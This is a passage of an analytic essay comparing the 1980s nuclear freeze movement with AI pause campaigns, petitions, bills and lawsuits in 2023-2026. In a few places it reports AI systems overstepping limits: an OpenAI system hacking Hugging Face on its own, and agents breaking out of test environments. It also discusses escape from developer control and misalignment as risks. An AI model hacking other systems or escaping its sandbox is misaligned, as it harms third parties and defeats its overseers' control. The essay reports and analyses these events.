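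Other influences had nothing to do with Reagan or the protesters. As early as 1968 and 1972, studies for the Soviet General Staff had concluded that troops could not fight their way across an irradiated Europe. Savranskaya and Blanton show that the plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000 also came from the General Staff, and that some of its members thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse it. But Gorbachev took the plan seriously. During a simulated attack, he refused to press the nuclear button "even for training purposes," and the Chernobyl reactor explosion of April 1986 strengthened his view that security required disarmament.

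Reagan's convictions mattered too. When Gorbachev's abolition plan reached Washington, officials wanted to dismiss it as a publicity stunt, but Reagan wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down." The historian Melvyn Leffler argues that Reagan's sincerity and wish to negotiate reassured Gorbachev. In September 1987 Reagan overruled Weinberger, who wanted to keep some medium-range missiles with conventional warheads.

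Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons since 1945, so his dislike alone cannot explain why his policy changed when it did. Shultz gave his staff two reasons to take the abolition plan seriously: the president thought it was "a hell of a good idea," and it was "a political hot button." The second reason gave Reagan an argument to use with advisers who did not share his convictions. Conviction also explains START less well than INF, because Bush signed START without sharing Reagan's hope of abolishing nuclear weapons.

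### The charge of futility

Some critics on the left think the movement achieved nothing. Howard Lisnoff, a writer who canvassed for the freeze in Rhode Island, says in CounterPunch that it "made no demands on power." He remembers a worker from a nuclear submarine yard happily signing his petition because signing committed the worker to nothing.

This is a fair description of many supporters. But Lisnoff also says that Reagan "completely ignored the Freeze as if it didn't exist," while White House papers show officials organizing a national campaign against it. He also judges the movement by the state of the world decades later, when governments were abandoning treaties and modernizing their arsenals. The INF treaty did end in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of violating it and withdrew. But it lasted 32 years and led to the destruction of almost 2,700 missiles, which was an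 accomplishment regardless of who deserves the credit.

### What evidence would decide it

Wittner, Knopf, Cortright and Maar all argue that protest moved the Reagan administration toward arms control. For 1982 they have documents in which officials say so, but there is no evidence as good for the later years. The most useful American record would be a full account of the discussions in late 1984 about returning to the Geneva talks. If officials mainly discussed Congress and public opinion, that would support the argument that protest influenced policy. If they thought the buildup had given them enough to bargain with, that would support Bush's explanation.

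The Soviet General Staff's archives remain closed. Internal papers from 1985 and 1986 might show whether planners cited Western protest as a reason to expect a deal, or cared only about the Pershing missiles and the budget.

Comparing weapons could also help show whether protest had an influence. The missiles that drew the most protest, the Pershing II and the ground-launched cruise missile, were eliminated, and Congress halved the planned MX deployment. Sea-launched cruise missiles, which needed no bases near European towns, survived, and American negotiators refused Soviet requests to limit them. That pattern fits the view that protest influenced which weapons were cut. But the Pershing II was also the weapon the Soviets feared most, so a fair test would need to compare weapons that worried Moscow equally but caused very different levels of public concern.

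### Putting a number on it

A study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, examined whether protests against AI could work. It estimated the freeze movement's influence at 20–40 percent for Reagan's shift and 5–15 percent for the treaties that followed.

Each of these figures is the chance of the event with the protests minus the chance without them, not a share of the credit. If the treaties had a 30 percent chance without any protest, the estimate implies a 35 to 45 percent chance with it. Assuming protest never made a treaty less likely, the chance that it was decisive, given that the treaties happened, would then be between 5 in 35 and 15 in 45, or roughly 14 to 33 percent. If the treaties had a 70 percent chance without protest, the same estimate gives only about 7 to 18 percent. The study does not state a starting probability, so its figures are not enough to determine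 how much credit the movement deserves.

The study calls its ranges confidence intervals, but they have no statistical basis. The author set them by judgment after two to four hours of research on each case, and disclosed having taken part in AI protests. An earlier version defined influence as 100 percent minus the chance that the event would have happened anyway. The author changed this definition after a reader objected that it treats the event as certain once people protest, which exaggerates their effect.

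Its evidence on the freeze is also thin. It relies on two pieces of evidence that Wittner also uses, Reagan's "I'm with you" and Shultz's recollection of the president's 1983 remark about going to see Andropov, so it adds little independent support to Wittner's case. It describes the first outcome as Reagan's move toward a "nuclear freeze," which he never made. It also treats INF and START together, although protest is linked much more clearly to INF, through the zero option, than to START.

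The study's ranking, which puts the movement's effect on Reagan's language above its effect on the treaties, is more believable than its numbers. White House records tie the movement directly to Reagan's change of language, while the treaties also depended on Gorbachev. For the language alone, 20–40 percent may be too low. The study gives no estimate for the 1992 testing law, where the freeze campaign's own strategy is easiest to trace.

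## AI pause campaigns, 2023–2026

An open letter first brought the idea of an AI pause to a wide public. On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If the labs would not agree quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Tens of thousands of people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, who announced his own new AI company that July, but no major lab agreed to the pause.

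PauseAI, a grassroots group, started that May. LongtermWiki's *Pause AI* describes its aim as an international pause on the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI, until developers prove they are safe. The group spread to several continents and worked mainly through protests and lobbying. LongtermWiki credits it with no documented policy victories. That is a fair assessment of its effect on legislation, but laws alone would not show whether the group changed what politicians were willing to say.

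In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a much shorter statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would far surpass people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The signers ranged from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI, to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The statement dropped the earlier letter's six-month limit and its GPT-4 threshold, which newer models had long since passed.

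### Wider alliances in the spring of 2026

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, committed its endorsers to keeping humans in charge of AI. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute endorsed it, but so did the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. These organizations disagree about many other issues, and most had members who would never have joined an AI safety group.

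Protesters also gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices that month. Stop the AI Race, one of the groups organizing such protests, has an unusually precise demand. It wants the head of every major lab to promise publicly to pause frontier development if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same. The writer Robin Sloan joined one of its marches, from OpenAI to Anthropic, because the group was asking for something specific that the companies could conceivably do. Sloan would have stayed home if the theme had been that AI is bad.

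An executive could promise to stop if all competitors stopped too, and would lose no ground to them by doing so. But because the promise is conditional, it would not make any lab stop by itself. If one lab refused to make the promise, or made it and was not believed, all the others would be free to continue.

In April, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved a measure requiring the city to get their consent before granting large tax subsidies. Developers were building a very large data center there for OpenAI and Oracle. The vote was a win for opponents of data centers, but it did not stop the project or restrict what anyone could train in a data center.

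### The July petition

In July an OpenAI system, acting on its own, hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Later that month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies petitioned the U.S. government, according to MediaPost's *AI Developers Call For Slowdown, Could Stifle Ad Industry* (2026). The signers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to Euronews' *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026).

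According to Fortune (2026), the petition asked Washington to back work with other countries on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI systems take over AI research. The signers wanted governments to be able to slow AI down but did not ask them to do it now, so both headlines made the petition sound stronger than it was.

Campaigners worried mainly about the combination of recursive self-improvement and misalignment. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems take over designing and training their successors, so each generation may arrive faster than people could have built it. A misaligned system has goals or behavior that its developers did not intend, and these may appear only once it has more autonomy. If both happen together, a flaw could pass from one generation to the next before anyone finds it.

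Some signers went further in their own statements. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that the labs had to coordinate to slow down the race, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The obstacles, Axios reported, were that roughly 40 percent of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI and that American labs and officials feared that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

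The signers were a small minority of the companies' staff but included many prominent researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, compared the signatures with the companies' headcounts in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and wrote that "a lot more than 4% of the biggest names signed." Before the Hugging Face attack, he had opposed forcing the labs to slow down, partly because the tools for doing it were poor. People who thought a pause was premature could therefore support this petition, though they could not have supported the 2023 letter.

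### September: a resignation and a bill

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then resigned from Anthropic, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives." The same day Evan Hubinger, who still led stress-testing of the alignment of Anthropic's models, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Two days later Gao, after five years at OpenAI, wrote that AI might kill everyone. The advocacy group Irreplaceable soon collected these remarks on the web page for its *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, under the heading "In their own words."

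Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas were meanwhile promoting a bill that went well beyond the July petition. Supporters were collecting signatures for it by September 10, and lawmakers formally unveiled it on September 23. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that it would also pause the development of advanced AI until federal safeguards were in place.

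Congress could end the bill's pause by creating the safeguards, but the ban on superintelligence has no such condition, so it is stricter than the 2025 statement, which allowed that scientists and the public might one day approve. A supporter's summary in Resistbot's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!* also lists harsh penalties for violators, an independent board of technical experts and a push for a worldwide ban, which matters because an American law alone could not bind a laboratory in China.

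Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sought a halt through the courts. Florida had sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in late September it asked the judge for a temporary order halting the development of new OpenAI models until the company had additional safety measures in place (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). The state argued that OpenAI could not properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*), and it used the company's own safety warnings as evidence. Uthmeier is a Republican and Sanders sits with the Democrats, so by the end of September politicians on both sides were asking for some kind of halt.

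### "Freeze AI Now"

Irreplaceable launched in August 2026. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) describes its founders as climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national labor unions. The group sums up its program as "a say," "a stake" and "a slowdown." It wants ordinary Americans to decide how AI is used and share in its economic benefits, and it wants to prevent the development of systems that threaten human existence.

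Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets aside 2026 for recruiting and 2027 for building a coalition around a shared federal agenda. The group intends to press candidates for commitments in 2028, push a new president and Congress to act within their first hundred days in 2029, and have binding rules in force by January 1, 2030. Coxon and Gao were warning about a danger that might arrive before then, and by September the group had added a more urgent slogan, "Freeze AI Now."

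Irreplaceable openly took the word "freeze" from the nuclear movement. Its page for the walkout says that experts called a nuclear freeze naive, that a million people filled Central Park on June 12, 1982, and that "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink." It then says, "They walked out in 1982. Now it's our turn." The crowd was probably nearer 750,000, and June 12 was a Saturday, so few of them would have left work or school to attend.

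The walkout took place on Tuesday, October 20. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) described the demand as a national freeze and greater public oversight. KQED reported that the protesters wanted a pause so that the public and Congress could set rules for developing and using AI. Neither account specifies which models the pause would cover, though the 2023 letter had tried to.

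The partners included Public Citizen, National Nurses United, the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and Stop the AI Race. Most were progressive organizations experienced in mass protest, and the list had little of the religious and conservative support that the Pro-Human Declaration had attracted. The partners also brought their own concerns, and one sign outside OpenAI read "Water For People, Not Data Centers."

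Shortly before the walkouts, Irreplaceable's map listed 22 sites, 19 of them college campuses. KQED reported rallies across 50 cities and campuses, so either the organizers added many sites late or the map was incomplete. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco.

### The lawsuit of November 12

Three weeks later Irreplaceable's education fund joined Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI in a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The four nonprofits asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press, 2026). Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) singled out systems that spread biological weapons and cyberattacks.

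The case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people who have lost money or property sue over unlawful business practices and ask for an injunction. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement of AI systems;
- developing superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence, which the plaintiffs take to mean AI broadly as smart as humans;
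- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The hacking claim is the easiest to connect with existing law, because breaking into computers is already a crime and AI agents had recently done it. No statute forbids building a machine as intelligent as a person, so the plaintiffs have to persuade a court that doing so is dangerous enough to be unlawful. They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance.

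The nonprofits must also show an injury of their own. They say they had to divert staff and money from planned work to deal with the threat from AI. The argument has some legal support, since California's Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a medical association in 2023.

Much of the complaint consists of the executives' own warnings. It quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, saying in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world," and Dario Amodei of Anthropic putting the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 25 percent. These remarks help show that the companies knew of a risk, but they do not establish that a particular model is dangerous. As of November 13, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

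CBS News reported a separate lawsuit with nearly the opposite complaint, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Whatever the suit's merits, companies that arrange a pause among themselves risk antitrust claims, because they are competitors agreeing to hold back a product. A pause imposed by a government or a court would largely avoid that problem.

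### What the demands would halt

| Demand | What would stop | Who would have to stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs | At least six months |
| PauseAI, from May 2023 | Frontier AI development | Developers in all countries | Developers prove it safe |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Everyone | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
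| Stop the AI Race, 2026 | Frontier model development | Every major lab, if all the others stop | No end date |
| AI company staff, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Nobody yet; governments would prepare the tools | Not applicable |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence; advanced AI development | Developers under U.S. law | Permanently for superintelligence; until federal safeguards exist for the rest |
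| Florida's motion, September 2026 | New OpenAI models | OpenAI | Additional safety measures are in place |
| Irreplaceable, October 2026 | AI development, without a stated threshold | Developers in the United States | The public and Congress set rules |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit, November 2026 | Developing or deploying new models | Five companies | Safety guardrails and public accountability are in place |

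The end condition for the lawsuit comes from Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI* (2026).

After 2023 the campaigns mostly stopped asking for a pause of fixed length and asked for one that would last until a condition was met. This answers the objection that six months might pass with nothing achieved, but it makes the length of the pause depend on who decides that the condition has been met. A developer and a PauseAI volunteer could disagree about whether the same test results showed that a model was safe. The bill would at least give the decision to a public body.

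As the demands became more enforceable, they also became more national in scope. A judge in San Francisco or Tallahassee can order an American company to stop work, but only governments acting together could bind both American and Chinese developers. The three demands that would apply to every country rely on persuasion.

### Support and salience

Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to a poll that AP-NORC published in October 2026. LongtermWiki puts support for a pause at about 70 percent in American polls. The results are compatible but measure different things. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still want better testing rather than a legal halt, so the AP-NORC result is evidence of a large potential audience for the campaigns, not of agreement with any row in the table. People could also answer very differently if asked what they would accept if China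 kept going.

Salience is harder to establish. Irreplaceable's plan suggests that it was limited, since the group hopes to make AI "an issue nobody can dodge" in 2028, which implies that politicians could still dodge it in 2026. According to the plan, the public is angry about data centers, electricity bills, layoffs and the effects of AI on children. A voter who cares intensely about an electricity bill may help oppose a data center without having any view on superintelligence.

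The November 3 midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quoted an assessment that voters had sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI." Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, went further, arguing that voters wanted a pause on AI itself.

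David Krueger is an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and the founder of Evitable, one of the partners in the October walkout. His advocacy doesn't make his reading wrong, but a congressional election is a poor test of it because voters were choosing between candidates who differed on the economy, the president and much else. People who vote against a local data center may object to its noise and water use rather than to AI. Better evidence would be a ballot question on a pause, like those of 1982, or an exit poll in which voters named AI as their reason without prompting.

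Campaign money is slightly firmer evidence that the politics had changed. Leading the Future, a political committee opposed to AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that the committee reported no new donations in the last quarter before the election, while committees favoring AI safety had become a major source of funds. Donors had evidently come to see safety as worth spending on, but they are not typical voters, and a candidate who favors regulation need not favor a pause.

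### Coverage and mobilization

Fortune, Axios and Euronews reported on the July petition, and an advertising trade publication discussed what a slowdown would mean for its readers. The Associated Press broke the news of the November lawsuit, which Reuters and CBS also reported. KQED and Boston 25 News covered the October walkout as a local event. These are only a handful of stories, not a full count, but they suggest that national editors were more interested in insiders' warnings and lawsuits than in students leaving class.

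Mobilization was small. Nobody has published a reliable national total for the walkout. If each of the 50 sites had drawn two dozen people, as OpenAI's office did, about 1,200 would have taken part, roughly as many as signed the July petition. This illustrative figure could be far too low, since a campus with thousands of students may well have drawn a bigger crowd than an office in an industrial part of San Francisco. Resistbot's petition for the Sanders–Casar bill had 645 signers at one count.

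*AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same complaint. It says that only a little over 1,000 people had committed to a proposed march on Washington named after the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, fewer than already worked on AI safety. It also says that almost none of the major AI safety organizations had tried coalition-building or activism, and that until recently PauseAI was the only exception that its author knew of. If so, the low numbers partly reflect how little anyone had tried to organize people. Irreplaceable was about two months old when it held its October walkout, so the walkout is a weak test of what the group can do.

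### The companies' responses

The companies moved further toward a pause in the autumn of 2026 than in the three years after the open letter. At a staff meeting reported on September 11, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). This followed the public warnings, staff resignations and disclosures about AI agents breaking out of their test environments.

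The next day Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He gave the speed of progress since the summer as one reason and wanted work on preventing risks to have time to catch up. He did not propose a halt, and wrote that progress "will still seem fast."

Later in September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models, "at a real competitive cost," according to Altman and Brockman's essay of November 30. Downing (2026), in *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, reported on September 30 that the pause had begun the week before, which would be before Florida's motion. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reported that an OpenAI spokesperson said it came after "Florida's filing." Both accounts can be true if the spokesperson meant the lawsuit filed in June. Either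 way, OpenAI was not obeying a court order, and it said it would resume once it had additional safeguards.

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits for the whole industry, with perplexity as the shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Labs usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

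The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI measures loss on private computer code that it keeps out of the training data. It gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.76 for the point at which models began solving open mathematical problems. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 over that span, so the labs would have to agree on limits to within a few hundredths. Under the plan from Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, they would not cross the first limit until their monitoring of AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone.

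Altman and Brockman endorsed the general idea on November 30. They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards required before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people themselves become more capable. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their statement that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender "humanity's control over its own future." Brockman had also helped fund Leading the Future.

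Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 by publishing his company's loss figures and explaining why he doubted the measure. Each lab tests its models on its own code, and repetitive code is easier to predict, so one lab can have a lower loss than another without having a better model.

His other objection is that a limit on loss applies only to the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Labs then train the model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. In Kaplan's figures, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, so a limit based on loss would have treated them the same. Such a limit would also push labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Anthropic warned "may be a more dangerous path."

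These are strong objections to using perplexity alone, but they don't rule out a limit based on several measures. Kaplan also discussed placing outside evaluators inside the labs, which neither OpenAI essay did. Without an outside check, each company would report its own score on a private test.

### Congress, the White House and China

On November 30, Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for AI legislation and lists steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Stanton reports that Amodei warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Casar and several AI safety experts thought the proposals would still allow dangerous progress, and Casar repeated the demand to ban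 AI "too powerful for humans to control."

The Sanders–Casar bill had little chance in the outgoing Congress, where AI legislation had largely stalled. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reported renewed demands for a halt in late November, after Meta's chief warned that superintelligence was arriving. Democratic leaders had said they wanted to regulate AI, but a Democratic majority would not necessarily support a pause, and Trump could veto whatever the new Congress passed.

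Trump's position shifted during the autumn. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax," the Associated Press reported. In October a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met for the first time and commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to Hashim and Irwin. By early November Trump was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," according to Bloomberg.

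The United States and China also began talking about AI. After a summit in September, the American government announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain under human control. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. Neither government announced a limit on how capable its AI systems could become.

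## Whether the freeze precedent carries over to AI

In the autumn of 2026, writers and activists began arguing over whether opponents of AI development should copy the nuclear freeze campaign. Lovely thinks they should. Forsberg's plan was simple, ambitious and bilateral, which Lovely says made it appeal to people with no technical training. The campaign grew out of the antiwar left but also recruited labor unions, retired admirals and people who wanted a balanced budget. Lovely calls the AI companies' race to replace workers the "Obsoleting Project" and says people who want to stop it need not "reinvent the wheel."

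Irreplaceable, which organized the October walkout, credits the 1982 rally with moving Washington and Moscow back from the brink. But the two governments did not sign the INF treaty until five and a half years later, and their relations worsened before they improved. David Meyer is more cautious in his Politics Outdoors post *Froze and reversed the arms race* (2026). He writes that Gorbachev made the agreements possible, and that "it's never one event, action, demonstration, statement, or lawsuit" that makes the difference.

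Rothman (2026) attacks the comparison in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, published in the conservative magazine National Review. He calls the people who want to freeze AI its "most dogmatic opponents" and quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer's description of the nuclear freeze as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity."

At least one conservative, Maness (2026), wants to apply the lessons of nuclear policy to AI, in *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*, a column for the conservative site Townhall. The freeze is a different precedent, because its supporters were protesting against much of that policy. Nobel laureates and religious leaders who met at the Vatican in July came closer to the freeze. They urged governments to halt the nuclear and AI arms races and asked the public to mobilize, according to Diaz-Maurin (2026), in *AI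 for peace*. Coral, in *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, considers nuclear weapons a counterproductive analogy for AI and recommends the Human Genome Project instead.

### Krauthammer's objections

A 1986 review in Partisan Review gives the reasoning behind Krauthammer's insult. He thought the freeze was a sentiment rather than a plan. It was meant to bring safety, quick action and arms reductions, but he argued that it would weaken deterrence, delay arms control and give up the leverage needed to get reductions.

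The argument about leverage has held up best, because the INF treaty depended on American missiles that a freeze in 1982 would have blocked. The same reasoning suggests that a country ahead in AI should not stop alone, because it could trade its lead for a mutual halt. The argument is much weaker against a mutual halt, since that is what the leverage would be used to get.

The AI version of the deterrence argument is that America needs better models to defend itself. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that because cyberattacks are already common, no sane leader would give up advanced security tools. A pause on new models would leave defenders with the tools they have, just as the freeze would have left both arsenals in place. But deterrence would probably have survived a nuclear freeze better than cyber defense would survive an AI pause that attackers ignored,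 because old warheads could still destroy a city, while an old security tool may fail against a new attack.

In *Reagan's critics fumbling to save face*, a column written after Reagan's death in 2004, Krauthammer made the broader argument that security depended on the intentions and power of the people who possessed weapons, not on the number of weapons. Many opponents of an AI pause reason similarly when they say democracies have to build advanced AI before dictatorships do.

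Whether they are right depends on the main danger. Who builds AI first matters a great deal if the main risk is that a hostile government will use it to attack or dominate others. But a democratic owner offers much less protection if developers are likely to lose control of a misaligned system. Krauthammer never had to consider that risk, because a Pershing missile had no goals of its own.

The Free Beacon article also states that "unilateral disarmament does not work," which is a fair objection to some of the current demands. The October walkout called for a national freeze, although Lovely counts bilateralism among the nuclear plan's strengths. Irreplaceable adopted the nuclear movement's name but not bilateralism, its most popular condition.

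The article's main historical evidence is that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Nonproliferation Treaty, which recognized five nuclear-armed states. This is less relevant because the treaty tried to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, while the freeze would have restrained two governments that already had thousands. The treaty's record is better evidence of whether governments can stop AI from spreading than of whether the leading developers can agree to stop developing it.

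### More builders, but still two main governments

Two governments owned nearly all the weapons that the freeze would have covered, but private companies build the most capable AI systems. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, warn that companies competing for an advantage may undervalue national interests. They take the contrast between governments and companies from a 2023 article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison.

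A voluntary halt becomes more fragile as the number of builders grows. Suppose each participant has an independent 90 percent chance of keeping its promise. The chance that all of them keep it is 81 percent with two participants and 48 percent with seven. Companies would watch one another, so their choices would not be independent, but a single defector could give all the others a reason to resume.

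Companies are also easier to restrain than the Soviet Union was, because Congress can order an American lab to stop training a model. Kissinger and Allison described China as the only other AI superpower, so the two governments together might still be able to bind most leading developers. The number of companies is therefore a serious obstacle to a pledge among executives, but much less of one to a treaty that each government enforces at home.

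The superpowers could destroy the INF missiles because they knew the number and location of the missiles. But even a treaty could not recall an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the numbers that make it work. The Free Beacon article reports that Chinese hackers used such a model against Taiwanese government websites. A pause could stop the release of stronger models, but people would keep the copies they had already downloaded.

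### Checking a halt

Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat. Fujimoto and Benz cite the INF treaty, which banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable method for detecting harmful AI behavior before it happens. Researchers who study the inner workings of models hope to develop one, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

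Any rule that lets developers resume once they prove a model is safe has a serious verification problem, because inspectors have to establish that the model will behave well. A freeze is easier to verify because they only have to establish that nobody is training a more capable model. Forsberg's allies made a similar argument when they said a total ban was easier to check than a ceiling.

Fujimoto and Benz also describe AI as a digital technology that advances in small laboratories and computing clusters, while nuclear weapons need large facilities. That contrast is too strong for the most capable models. Lovely notes that the AI companies' projects are far larger than the Manhattan and Apollo programs, and construction on that scale is hard to hide.

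It is harder to tell what a data center is being used for. From outside, one that runs an existing model for customers may look much like one that trains a new model. Cruise missiles that could carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead posed the same problem in the 1980s. Some parts of a halt would also be easier to verify than others. Anyone can see a company release a model to the public, but only people with access to the company can see whether a new model is helping to design its successor, the activity that most worries many campaigners.

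In 1982 the Heritage Foundation argued that the freeze wrongly assumed verification would be easy. A few years later, the Soviet Union proposed inspections more intrusive than the United States would accept, so objections to verification can weaken when governments want an agreement. But governments cannot verify limits that nobody knows how to measure, so on verification the comparison favors the skeptics, particularly for AI improvements that need little extra computing.

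### A lead that keeps moving

Forsberg's supporters could call the freeze fair because they believed the two arsenals were roughly equal. Critics disagreed. A September 1982 article in Reason magazine argued that even a mutual, verifiable freeze would ratify a drastic change in the balance of forces.

Most American commentators believe the United States leads in AI. A freeze would preserve that lead, which should make it easier to defend in Washington than the nuclear freeze was. But China could object, as the Soviet Union did when it rejected a U.S. proposal in 1964, that a freeze would lock it into an inferior position.

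The same conflict exists among companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be sincere but does not want the industry to regulate itself. A leading company has a commercial reason to propose a halt, and its rivals have a reason to refuse. Yet Karpf reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run rival companies, responded favorably.

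The most damaging difference between the two cases is probably that a lead in AI may be more valuable than a lead in warheads. Freeze supporters could argue that a few hidden bombs hardly mattered beside an arsenal of 20,000. But a company that secretly trained one much better model could use it to speed up its research and widen its lead. Cheating would therefore bring larger gains, so both verification and penalties would have to be stronger.

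A lead does give campaigners one advantage, because a country that is ahead can slow down for a while without losing its position. But the lead may be less secure than it looks. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think China could probably steal the method for training an advanced system, and perhaps the system itself.

### A weapon and a product

Almost nobody would have missed the MX missile, but a pause on new AI models would affect many users and investors. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and many companies' profits depend on better models. People would keep the products they already use but lose improvements they expect, and investors would lose much more. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

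A ballot question on an AI pause would probably face well-funded opposition, like the utilities' campaign in the Massachusetts vote on nuclear power. The first freeze votes faced no such opposition.

AI also has benefits that nuclear weapons did not. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure only a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, some people would die because of a long pause. A campaigner can answer that a catastrophe would kill far more, but still has to weigh the two losses. Forsberg did not face this tradeoff, because a nuclear freeze would not have delayed any cures.

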